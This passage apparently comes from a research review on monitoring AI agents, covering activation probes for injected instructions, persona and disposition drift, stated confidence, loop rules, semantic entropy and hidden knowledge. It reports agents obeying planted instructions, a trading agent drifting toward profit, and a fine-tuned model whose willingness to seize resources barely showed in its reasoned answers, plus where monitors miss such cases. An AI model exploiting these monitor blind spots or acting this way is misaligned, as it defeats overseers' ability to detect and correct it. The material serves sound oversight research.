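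On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map the probe decoded from the model. This suggests that many apparent failures to pursue the goal were really errors in the model's representation of the grid. But an imprecise map will make some wrong moves look right by chance, and the decoded map explained the model's moves less well overall, with 82.5% of moves optimal on it and 86.9% on the real grid, averaged over grid sizes. An observer who had the real grid from the prompt would not have predicted the next move better by using the decoded map instead.

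The activations also contained something like a plan. A decoder predicted the model's next move correctly 66% of the time using activations from after the model had reasoned, compared with 42% using those from before. The activations from before reasoning were better for predicting longer sequences. From them, the decoder got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. This is still far too unreliable for a monitor that needs to know where an agent is heading.

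### Detecting a new instruction

Researchers have no agreed way to label examples of goal drift for training a probe. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that testing lacks a general criterion for goal drift and that the proposed measures are early and not standardised. Injected instructions are much easier to label because the researcher inserts them. Most activation-based methods for detecting "drift" have therefore detected injected instructions.

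Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, introduced the method known as TaskTracker. It records the model's activations at the last token of the user's request, records them again after the model has also read an outside document, and subtracts:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{Act}(\text{request} + \text{document}) - \mathrm{Act}(\text{request})$$

A linear probe then classifies the difference. On six models, the best probes had an AUROC of at least 0.99, including on types of attack absent from their training data. Two classifiers that read only the text did nearly as well on the main test set, scoring 0.988 and 0.974 with one of the models, compared with 0.996 for the probe. On a harder private set, the probe scored 0.934 and the better text classifier, whose training data resembled that set, scored 0.959. Retraining the probe on similar data raised its score to 0.989.

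TaskTracker's scores were about the same whether or not the model carried out the injected task. TaskTracker detects that the model has read something it recognises as an instruction. This is useful for security, but it doesn't show that the model's goal has changed.

*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to agents that take many steps. A step was labelled positive only if the latest tool result contained an attack, so a step in which the agent was still obeying an instruction planted five steps earlier would count as negative. Across eight models, the probes had an AUROC of 0.934 to 0.979 on applications and attacks they had not been trained on. A probe on the small open model Qwen3-8B did about as well on other models' transcripts as those models' own probes. The evidence of an attack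 was therefore in the text, and a customer of a closed model could look for it with a small open one.

High scores in this kind of test can also be misleading. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 using only seven numbers that describe the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts, without access to the model or the content of the texts. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) had earlier used a small test set to raise the same concern about an agent that operates a computer through screenshots.

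Kale and Vishwanath then tested ordinary probes at the same point in the same task, but with the attack removed. The probes typically flagged 80% of these harmless cases in applications they had been trained on. Adding such cases to the training data, along with harmless notices formatted like attacks, cut the figure to 17%. The same data improved a text-only filter. In new applications, the improved probe raised even fewer false alarms but missed many attacks written as plain text.

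A probe for slow goal drift would face a worse version of this problem. Slow drift appears late in a run by definition, so a probe trained on early and late steps could score well by detecting how long the conversation was. Its training data would need pairs of agents at the same step, with similar histories, where only one had drifted. Menon and colleagues' takeover runs come close to this, since some models recovered when given the same history that caused others to drift.

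The injection probes would probably miss the trading agent's decline because the emails that pushed it toward profit contained complaints and arguments but no orders, and their effect built up over many quarters.

### Changes of persona and of model

Persona drift is closer to a gradual change. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes it as a model's tendency, over the course of a conversation, to move away from the personality its provider specified. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured it in the activations of three open-weight models. They averaged each model's activations while it played hundreds of characters, such as a jester or an oracle, and subtracted this average from the activations of its normal assistant persona. This gave them a direction along which they could place any later reply.

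In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models' activations stayed near the assistant end of this direction when the models helped with programming or writing. They moved away from it when users sought emotional support or pressed the models about their own nature. Models further from the assistant end were more likely to answer a harmful request on the next turn, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Keeping the activations within their normal range along this direction cut harmful answers to a set of role-playing attacks by nearly 60% without reducing performance on standard tests.

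The word "drift" may overstate how gradual the change was. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, so the models seem to have responded mainly to what they had just read. A monitor reading the text could presumably predict much of the movement from the same messages. The measure also concerns character, not goals. A trading agent that maximised profit in the calm, methodical manner of a good assistant might hardly move along this direction.

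The trading agent might also change because its provider has replaced or retrained the model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) studied this kind of change by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. The tests included questions about whether the model would take more resources or influence than its task needed. When three-quarters of the advice was harmful, the model's answers looked almost unchanged when it reasoned first. With reasoning switched off, it gave the acceptable answer 30 percentage points less often than a version trained only on good advice.

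The model's activations shifted steadily as the share of harmful advice grew, so measuring them would have revealed a change that didn't show in its usual answers. But Kaplan took those measurements with the model's reasoning turned off, and its answers shifted then too. A customer who could turn off reasoning could have detected the change by asking the model questions.

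## Confusion and coming errors

An agent can keep its goal and still fail because it lacks or misjudges something it needs to act correctly. Suppose a company's nightly backup has stopped working, and an agent has to find out why and fix it. The agent could be confused in three ways.

An AI model asked to fix a failing backup may not have the information to identify the cause. If the relevant log is on a server it can't reach, it may hedge, ask for access, or try one plausible repair after another. It may instead be confidently wrong. For example, it might set the backup program's time limit to 3,600 to allow an hour, wrongly recalling that the program counts in seconds rather than minutes, and then report that the job is done. Or it may have lost track of the task. Forty steps in, it might restart a service it has already restarted twice, or begin repairing a fault unrelated to backups.

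Ignorance usually shows in the traffic as hedging, extra searches and answers that change from one run to the next. An agent that has lost track repeats itself or contradicts its earlier steps, and a monitor with the whole log can check for both. The wrong time limit may leave no sign at all. "I set the limit to 3,600 seconds" reads the same whether the program counts in seconds or minutes, so a monitor would have to know the program or look up its manual. (An answer can also contradict something that the model has correctly computed, which is a different fault.)

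Waiting for a visible sign of failure is often too slow. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs of command-line coding agents. In half the runs, the agent had made the decisive error by step 7. The median run was beyond recovery by about step 12, but the first visible sign of failure came at about step 16. Most of the errors were mistakes about facts or evidence. The annotators knew how each run had ended, which makes early errors much easier to spot, and "beyond recovery" means only that the agent didn't recover. Zhao and colleagues also point out that some failures can be recognised only by a reader who knows which requirement the agent broke.

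### Stated confidence

The easiest way to estimate an agent's confusion is to ask it how confident it is. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had five open-weight models report their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step while they searched the web for answers to hard questions. The confidence reported at the last step separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.85. It beat four measures based on output probabilities for every model and benchmark tested, and any customer can ask for it without access to those probabilities.

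The measures worked poorly earlier in the run. Halfway through, none had an average AUROC above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, none had reached 0.70. The models were also far too confident, reporting 77% confidence on average at the halfway point when only 31% of the runs would succeed. Flagging every run below 90% confidence at that point would have caught 96% of the failures, but only 64% of the flagged runs would have failed, barely more than the 62% failure rate overall. At the last step, the same threshold caught 76% of the failures, and 88% of the flagged runs had failed.

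Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found a similar bias. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a success rate of 77%. Predictions made before the work began tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews of the finished work, though the difference was not always significant. This seems to conflict with the strong last-step result for search agents. One possible reason for the difference is that a search agent has either found a confirming page or hasn't, whereas an agent reviewing its own work has to find a mistake it has already missed. Telling the agents to look for bugs gave the best-calibrated estimates.

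*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps. The models' stated confidence did not consistently beat even a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all points in a run also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the run.

Even accurate confidence at each step isn't enough to calculate the chance that the whole run will succeed, because errors may cluster in the same runs. An agent that is rightly 95% sure of each of ten steps could complete from 50% to 95% of its runs without an error, depending on how much the errors cluster.

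### Loops and changes of direction

Some harnesses check whether an agent is repeating itself. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a harness that inserts a reminder after five identical tool calls in a row, and any change in the arguments resets the count. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) sets the limit at three calls, which one model reached in 12.4% of its runs. It also counts reasoning as stalled when more than 75% of the distinct words across two consecutive pieces of reasoning appear in both. One agent met this test by repeatedly announcing that it was giving up. A customer who can't see the written reasoning can only use the rule about tool calls.

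These rules detect only exact repetition, so an agent that alternates between two useless commands would not trigger the rule about tool calls. They also can't predict whether the run will fail. *From Sequence to Structure* (2026) reports an average repetition score of 0.981 at the point of failure in failed runs, but successful runs can be repetitive too. In *What Resolve Rate Hides*, Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) describe two coding agents that fixed the same bug, one in 10 steps with no failed actions and the other in 49 steps with repeated failures. Across 2,500 runs, repeated searching was the most stable of the warning signs they tested. They treat it as a clue to which tasks are hard, not as a way to judge a single run.

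Backtracking is an even weaker sign of trouble, because good searchers do it often. Li and colleagues looked for phrases such as "let me try a different approach" and found at least one change of direction in 87% of runs on their hardest web-search benchmark, averaging 8.5 per run. The phrase list missed about a quarter of the changes, so the true figures are probably higher.

In one of these runs, the agent was looking for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% as it tried one clue after another. Then it combined the clues, found the right man and finished at 95%. A monitor that stopped the agent at 55% would have ended the run one step before it found the answer.

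This helps explain why early confidence predicts so little. In the five steps before an agent's last change of direction, the correlation between its confidence and its eventual success was below 0.15. Five steps after the change, it was between 0.3 and 0.5. But a monitor can't identify the last change while the run is still in progress.

Confidence was more informative in command-line tasks, where the AUROC halfway through was 0.66 to 0.78 for three models. Agents changed direction less often there, and Li and colleagues suggest this is because commands alter files and make an approach hard to abandon. For web research, they recommend waiting for the final answer and restarting if confidence is low. With a similar number of steps, this produced more correct answers than interrupting the agent to make it reflect.

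### Semantic entropy

A monitor can also ask an agent the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Answers with different wording can mean the same thing, such as "the disk is full" and "there is no space left on the drive". Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar addressed this in 2023 with semantic entropy, which groups the answers by meaning before measuring how spread out they are.

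Suppose the monitor copies the backup agent's session ten times and asks each copy why the backup failed. The ten answers all use different words. Six of them blame a full disk, three blame an expired password and one blames the network. *HalluScan* (2026) gives the formula for the version that uses only counts:

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{M} p_k \log p_k$$

where $M$ is the number of groups and $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$. With natural logarithms, the ten answers give

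$$H = -(0.6 \log 0.6 + 0.3 \log 0.3 + 0.1 \log 0.1) \approx 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90$$

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers had blamed the disk, and 2.30, the maximum for ten answers, if each had named a different cause. A method that compared only the wording would give 2.30 here, because no two answers are worded alike.

Another language model usually does the grouping, putting two answers together if each implies the other. This can split answers that a person would combine. "Old logs have filled the disk" implies "The disk is full", but not the reverse, so the two could end up in separate groups.

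Counting answers requires no output probabilities. *Semantic Energy* (2025) describes another version that weights each answer by the model's probability of producing it, so the monitor needs access to those probabilities. Both versions need an active monitor, because a log contains only one answer, and the entropy of one answer is always zero. Repeating an agent's actions is harder than repeating a question, since ten copies of the backup agent would need ten copies of the server.

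In 2025 and 2026, researchers found that semantic entropy still detects errors that come from ignorance but often misses confident ones. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) separated wrong answers that varied across 15 samples from those that stayed the same in all of them. Semantic entropy distinguished the varying errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. For the consistent errors, the AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, about as good as guessing or worse. The definition nearly guarantees this result, because an error that never varies has the lowest possible entropy. More worryingly, larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many consistent ones, so this method can't detect a growing share of the errors that remain.

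Reasoning also makes errors more consistent. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, which leaves the weights unchanged. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the larger model on one mathematics benchmark, the chance of a match rose from 30% to 49%. Reasoning also prevented many errors, reducing the share of problems that the models got wrong more than half the time from 37% to 14%. So when a reasoning model's answers agree, they are still usually right, but agreement is less useful for detecting wrong answers.

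In the same experiment, a higher output probability for the answer predicted that the smaller model was right when reasoning was off, but wrong when reasoning was on. An alarm threshold set in one mode could therefore be misleading in the other.

For agents, semantic entropy still works fairly well but takes a lot of compute. Li and colleagues computed it from eight complete runs per question for two models. On web searches, its AUROC was 0.80 to 0.84, compared with 0.85 to 0.92 for the confidence stated at the end of a single run. On a set of expert-level questions, semantic entropy did better, with AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.82, compared with 0.76 and 0.74 for stated confidence.

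### A second model as a reader

Since an agent may repeat a confident error however often it is asked, a monitor may do better with another model. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have a second model read the first one's answer and measure how surprising it finds each token:

$$\mathrm{CMP} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_v(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

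Here $x$ is the question, $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the answer, and $p_v$ is the second model's probability for each token. The score is 2 if the second model gives every token a probability of 0.5, and 100 if it gives every token a probability of 0.01. In the paper's example, one model confidently states that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. The second model gives "1942" a low probability because the correct year is 1941.

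A passive monitor can predict a model's errors using only the model's text and a second model of its own. On a broad multiple-choice test, this method had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the uncertainty in the monitored model's own output probabilities. The monitor's model didn't have to be more capable than the monitored one. But on trivia questions, the monitored model's own probabilities often did about as well.

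Tan and colleagues compared how well a model's errors can be detected from its own activations and from another model's. A probe on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's own activations detected its consistent errors with an AUROC of 0.825. Probes on two 3-billion-parameter models given the same answers scored 0.81, and probes on two models with 70 billion or more parameters scored about 0.87. When the researchers combined the Qwen model's own probe with the probe on its 72-billion-parameter relative, the best weight for its own probe was zero. The larger model had presumably learned many of the facts that the smaller one got wrong.

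### What own-model access adds

These results leave open whether a model's activations contain any information about its coming errors that another model lacks. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this directly with three models of similar size (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B). They used three datasets of factual questions (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two of math problems (MATH and GSM1K).

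Each model answered every question, and the researchers recorded whether each answer was right. They then trained probes to predict this from activations at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. To predict whether Llama would be right, for example, one probe used Llama's own activations, and others used the activations of Gemma or Qwen as they processed the same question. Another used an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for uses such as search.

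On the full test sets, access to the model's own activations gave no general advantage. For factual questions, probes on another model did about as well as Llama's and Qwen's own. Gemma's own probes did slightly better than probes on the other models, but Gemma's activations were usually the best outside source for predicting the other two models, so they probably just represented the questions better. In mathematics, no model's own activations gave an advantage.

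Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was hiding an effect. Two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. If Gemma and Llama are both right or both wrong on 80 of 100 questions, a probe on Gemma that detects perfectly whether Gemma knows a fact, but detects nothing about Llama, will still predict Llama's result correctly on those 80. It will be wrong on the other 20.

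They therefore kept the same probes but scored them only on questions where one model was right and the other was wrong. They didn't retrain the probes on these questions, because a probe on Gemma could then have learned to predict the opposite of Gemma's result. The table shows how much higher the AUROC of a model's own probe was than that of the best probe on another model, averaged over layers. These figures come from a version of the test that also included the much larger Qwen3 32B as an outside reader.

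| Model whose errors the probe predicts | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.023 | +0.034 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.032 | +0.018 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.016 | +0.015 | +0.015 | −0.004 |

With the three original models, the advantage was statistically significant in all nine factual comparisons. Adding the larger model as a reader left seven of the nine significant. On GSM1K, own-model probes again had no advantage, though each pair of models disagreed on only about 140 to 220 problems.

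The difference between facts and mathematics makes sense because two similar models may have retained different facts from training, while a hard calculation is more likely to be hard for both. The results by layer also fit this explanation. The factual advantage was absent in the early layers and appeared about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the model, where other research suggests that models retrieve facts.

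Much of what the probes detected came from the names and nouns in the questions. When the researchers reduced each question to those words, probes kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance on the factual datasets. Questions about obscure people are likely to cause errors, and any reader can notice that a person is obscure without using a probe.

The advantage is also small in absolute terms. Own-model access helped most on the questions where the models disagreed, but both kinds of probe performed poorly there. The published differences imply that the own-model probes had average AUROCs of only about 0.50 to 0.58 on those questions, compared with roughly 0.74 to 0.80 on the full factual sets.

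A monitor with its own model can predict which questions an agent will get wrong about as well as someone with the agent's activations, as long as the two models tend to fail on the same questions. It can't tell in advance which questions only one model will get wrong, but it can answer each question itself and compare. If the answers conflict, at least one is wrong. The agent's activations might help slightly in deciding which, but predictions from them have an AUROC near 0.55, so looking up the fact would be far better. The experiments covered short questions and mostly small models, so the results could differ for an agent working in a private codebase that the monitor's model has never seen.

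A probe might have a larger advantage once the model has begun to reason. Kirin (2026) tested this in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, using logic puzzles and a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for each token. A probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before any answer appeared, predicted success with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities. On a second set of puzzles, token probabilities combined with simple facts about each puzzle's difficulty predicted success about as well as the probe.

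To rule out puzzle difficulty as the explanation, Kirin compared right and wrong attempts at the same puzzle. The probe scored the right attempt higher in 74% of 73 pairs, so it had detected something about the attempt itself. But a language model trained to read the same 48 tokens did about as well. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) likewise found that ten simple features of the visible answer matched or beat probes in ordinary text generation.

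Output probabilities can also predict errors nearly as well as a probe. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) tried to predict where a model would be vulnerable to misleading shortcuts in physics questions. A probe reached an AUROC of 0.760, compared with 0.480 for a language model judging the text and 0.668 for a check that queried the model twice. A predictor fitted to the uncertainty in the output probabilities reached 0.727, and with only 135 groups of questions, its difference from the probe could easily be chance.

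### Missed and unnecessary tool calls

For an agent, a coming error is often a missed or unnecessary tool call. Tatsat and Shater's probe for whether a step needs a tool was right on 75% of test steps for gpt-oss-20b and 71% for Gemma 3 27B. A monitor can compare the probe's output with the agent's next action and warn of a possible missed call when the probe indicates a need but the agent doesn't call a tool.

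In a replay of 760 recorded tasks, gpt-oss-20b failed to call a tool on 34.2% of the steps that needed one, and the probe flagged about three-quarters of these failures. In the main test, it detected a similar share, 74%, of all steps that needed a tool. The probe therefore seems to detect what the task requires and to be no more sensitive when a mistake is coming.

False alarms would be common. The probe indicated a need for a tool on 23% of the test steps that required none. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps that need a tool and 1,000 that don't, and the probe's errors are unrelated to the agent's. At the reported rates, the monitor would raise about 258 correct warnings of missed calls and 215 false ones.

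Warnings of unnecessary calls would be worse. The agent made such calls on only 7.7% of the steps that needed no tool, so the probe would have 77 to find. It would flag about 59 of them, along with about 171 calls that the agent was right to make. This is a rough estimate because Tatsat and Shater measured detection only for missed calls.

They argue that the probe reveals problems that logs don't, but they never measured how well logs reveal problems. Their comparison with a log-based monitor is a table of ratings such as "limited" and "low". The only alternative they tested was a simpler probe on the raw activations, which was more accurate, at 82% for gpt-oss-20b. They kept the less accurate probe because it uses features that a person can label and inspect.

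Those labels give some reason to think a text-only monitor would do well. For gpt-oss-20b, several of the most predictive features respond to numbers, measurements and formal language, which are all visible in the text. In one financial session, the probe's estimate rose to 0.88 when the user asked for Tesla's income statement and fell to 0.20 at a later step of the same request. A person reading the session could probably have made the same judgment.

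A monitor hardly needs to read anything to detect some failures. On a second benchmark, Gemma called a tool on 98.5% of the steps that didn't need one, which would be obvious from a count of its calls. For less obvious failures, the monitor still needs to be compared with a text-only reader.

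## Knowledge that the answer does not express

A model can give a wrong answer even when a probe on its activations identifies the right one. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that gave a high probability to "yes" when asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer, while a linear probe on its activations favoured "no". Earlier studies had found that such probes were slightly more accurate on factual questions than the models' own answers, and some researchers had compared the mismatch to deception.

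Liu and colleagues tested two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions. Probes on GPT-J's activations were more accurate than its answers on all three, by 0.7 percentage points on one set and 20.6 on another. Much of the advantage came from questions where the model was confidently wrong and the probe was appropriately uncertain. The probe and the model confidently contradicted each other in significant numbers on only one set. The comparison favoured the probes because they had learned from labelled examples and the models had not. After the researchers trained GPT2-XL on examples too, its answers were more accurate than the probe's on two of the three sets.

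The title of a later paper, *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024), gave the claim its usual wording. Orgad and colleagues drew 30 answers to each question from the model and used a probe to choose one. On trivia questions that the model usually got wrong, or for which no answer was clearly the most common, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points in some cases. But a probe applied to a different kind of task from the one it was trained on rarely did better than the output probabilities alone.

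### Measuring the gap

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) makes the claim precise. It measures a model's knowledge of a question by $K$, the fraction of pairs of one correct and one plausible wrong answer in which a score ranks the correct answer strictly higher. Knowledge is external if the score uses only output probabilities, and internal if it uses activations. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score ranks answers better than every external one.

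One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, giving eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%, and its probabilities ranked three of the eight pairs correctly. The researchers also asked the model whether each answer was true, and the probability it gave the word "True" ranked five pairs correctly. A linear probe ranked all eight correctly, but its highest score, for "Volvo Buses", was 0.465, so a monitor that accepted answers scoring above 0.5 would have rejected every answer.

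Across about 1,700 questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probe's $K$ was on average 40% higher than the best external score's. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked it above every wrong answer when the researchers added it by hand. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 attempts raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

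Part of the gap may come from training. The probe was trained on other questions about the same four kinds of fact, such as who wrote a book, while the external scores had no such training. A general tendency to rate answers too highly can't explain the gap, because $K$ depends only on how the answers are ranked. That tendency can matter a great deal when the model must answer yes or no.

### A model that always answers YES

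*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* examines how much of the gap requires internal access. The researchers gave 1,200 logic questions to Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Each question listed premises and a conclusion, and asked the model to say whether the conclusion followed in one word, YES or NO. The conclusion followed in half the questions, and in the rest a single edit, such as swapping "application" and "module" in a sentence about software tests, had made it invalid.

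The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A linear probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964 on logical structures absent from the probe's training data. The margin between the model's scores for YES and NO, which requires no training to compute, had an AUROC of 0.887.

Some of this signal reflected only how plausible the conclusion was, since a probe on the model's activations for the conclusion alone still scored 0.817. But when the edit had swapped who did what to whom, the conclusion-only probe fell to 0.592, while the probe with the premises scored 0.915. The model had therefore done some of the logical inference before it answered YES.

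A probe on a larger model, Phi-3.5-mini, scored 0.990 on the same questions, and that model's own answers were right 92% of the time. To check whether a conclusion follows, a monitor should therefore use a more capable model. The small model's activations are useful for finding what that model had computed but didn't express in its answers.

### From activations to one word

Suppose the margin averages 6 for valid conclusions and 4 for invalid ones, and varies little around those averages. The model answers YES whenever the margin is above 0, so it always answers YES. With a threshold of 5, most of its answers would be correct. In the real experiment, every margin was above 0, and the average was 4.6 standard deviations above it.

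If the model may choose only between the two words, the last steps are

$$m = u \cdot h, \qquad A = \begin{cases} \text{YES} & \text{if } m > 0 \\ \text{NO} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $h$ is the list of final activations and $u$ is the difference between the weights for YES and those for NO. Many different lists of activations produce the same margin, and margins of 4 and 6 produce the same word. Since the margin depends only on the activations and the word depends only on the margin, each step can lose information about the verdict but can't add any.

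The best possible reader of the final activations therefore does at least as well as the best reader of the margin, who does at least as well as someone who sees only the word. A particular probe can still do worse than the margin if it is trained on too few examples or reads the wrong layer. The argument also applies only to one-word answers. If a model writes out its reasoning before answering, it runs new computations, which may produce a verdict that wasn't present at the start.

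When a model's answers carry no information, measuring both the margin and a probe separates three cases:

| Case | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of a probe | What can recover the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threshold is misplaced | High | High | Output probabilities, or a better prompt |
| The verdict misses the output | Near 0.5 | High | Activations |
| There is no verdict | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | Nothing inside the model |

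The researchers call the middle case "concealment", but the term doesn't imply that the model is deliberately withholding anything. The bottom case means only that linear probes found no verdict; a more complex probe might find one.

Qwen3-0.6B's main problem was a misplaced threshold, but the probe outperformed the margin by 0.076, which means that a little of the verdict also did not reach the output. Another kind of failure is not in the table. When the researchers replaced YES and NO with the letters B and A, the margin of a 4-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.03 in one version of the prompt, meaning it ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards. No threshold can fix that, but a monitor with a few labelled examples could detect the reversal and flip the answers.

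### Moving the threshold

The researchers tried to repair the YES-only model by setting a single threshold for the margin. They chose the threshold using 29 of the 30 logical structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Placing the threshold at the median margin worked equally well without labels, but it relied on knowing that half the conclusions were valid. When monitoring a live agent, the share of the agent's judgements that should be yes is seldom known.

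Adding four worked examples to the prompt also raised accuracy to 81%. The examples moved the average margin almost exactly to the threshold and left the order of the questions largely unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.79. So a customer who could only send text could have made nearly the same correction without seeing the model's probabilities. Letting the model reason before answering raised accuracy further, to 90%.

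The right threshold depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. The researchers varied the phrasing, the answer words and the order of the options for five models. Across 90 combinations, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from the threshold, with a rank correlation of −0.93. A threshold chosen for one phrasing was only 63% to 83% accurate on another, so a monitor would have to choose a new threshold for each prompt.

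*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2025) reduced a similar gap by adjusting the model's activations while it ran. This requires control of the model, so it makes sense to try correcting the output scores first. But a question with four options would need more than one correction, and the single-threshold result doesn't show how well that would work.

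### Larger models and a maze

The table gives results for three sizes of Qwen3 on the logic questions. For "free answer", the researchers let the model write its reply normally, and for "forced choice" they allowed only the two answer words.

| Measure | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, forced choice | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
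| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The largest model's free answers were worse than the middle-sized model's because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO, a failure that is obvious from the text. The probe's lead over the margin shrank to about 0.01 in the two larger models. A probe gave the right verdict on 63% of the 82 questions that the 4-billion-parameter model got wrong.

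In a second task, the wording gave no clue to the answer. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and follows a list of moves, such as three units left and two units up, and the model has to judge whether a stated final position is correct. The wrong positions were the true end points of other paths, so a probe given only the stated position did no better than chance.

Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the AUROC was 0.538 for the margin and 0.581 for the probe, so the model had worked out almost nothing that a monitor could recover. On paths of two or three moves, the AUROC was 0.587 for the margin and 0.704 for the probe.

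The researchers conclude that output probabilities recover nearly everything at the sizes they tested. This fits the results on the logic questions, where the margin had 83% of the probe's advantage over guessing even in the smallest model, but on the short paths it had only 43%. When a model has partly worked something out, much of the result may therefore be readable only from its activations.

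### When the answer gives itself away

The researchers also had models write their own conclusions, which is closer to how most people use them. Two language models judged whether each conclusion was correct. By the stricter standard, ten features of the 4-billion-parameter model's visible answer, such as its length and format, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe. Adding the probe's information to the ten features didn't improve the prediction. Even before the model had written anything, four simple measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, predicted correctness better than every probe on new structures.

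Length and format helped in judging these models because the models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which are visible in the text. More capable models seldom do that, so these cues would presumably be less useful for judging them. The test found no information about correctness in the activations beyond what the text shows, but this doesn't prove that the activations contain none.

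Poor labels can make a probe look better than it is. The researchers counted 15.7% of conclusions as correct when they judged by keywords, and 5.5% when they applied the stricter standard. The keyword labels partly measured how an answer looked, so a probe could score well by detecting appearance without detecting correctness. The gap that Gekhman and colleagues measured is less open to this objection, because the length of a name such as "BMW" or "Volvo" is a poor clue to which company makes a bus.

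### Output probabilities in practice

If a threshold is misplaced, a monitor can recover the verdict from the output probabilities, provided the service returns them. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, returned log probabilities for the top 5 to 20 tokens. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return at most five, and only in some configurations. Five is usually enough for a YES-or-NO question. But the values vary slightly between identical requests, so a monitor comparing two close margins should average the values from several requests.

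A customer without the probabilities can sample repeatedly instead, though a badly misplaced threshold makes this slow. With the invented margins of 6 and 4, a random draw between the two words would give NO 0.25% of the time for a valid conclusion and 1.8% of the time for an invalid one. In 100 draws, NO would appear at least once for 84% of the invalid conclusions and 22% of the valid ones. Sampling would have worked faster on the real model, because the researchers' fitted threshold was 2.93, and at that margin NO would come up about 5% of the time.

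An agent's decisions are harder to reduce to one margin. An edit to a program may be hundreds of tokens long, and its probability depends both on variable names and on whether the agent has found the bug. A monitor could ask a copy of the agent whether the edit is correct and read the margin of that answer, but it would need a threshold suited to that question.

### Do frontier models have the same gap?

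Constantly answering YES is probably a fault of very small models. The 0.6-billion-parameter model already had a strong bias towards YES before its developers trained it to follow instructions, whereas the 4-billion-parameter model had almost none. The study included no model above 8 billion parameters and used only artificial English questions, so it can't show what knowledge the answers of larger models fail to express.

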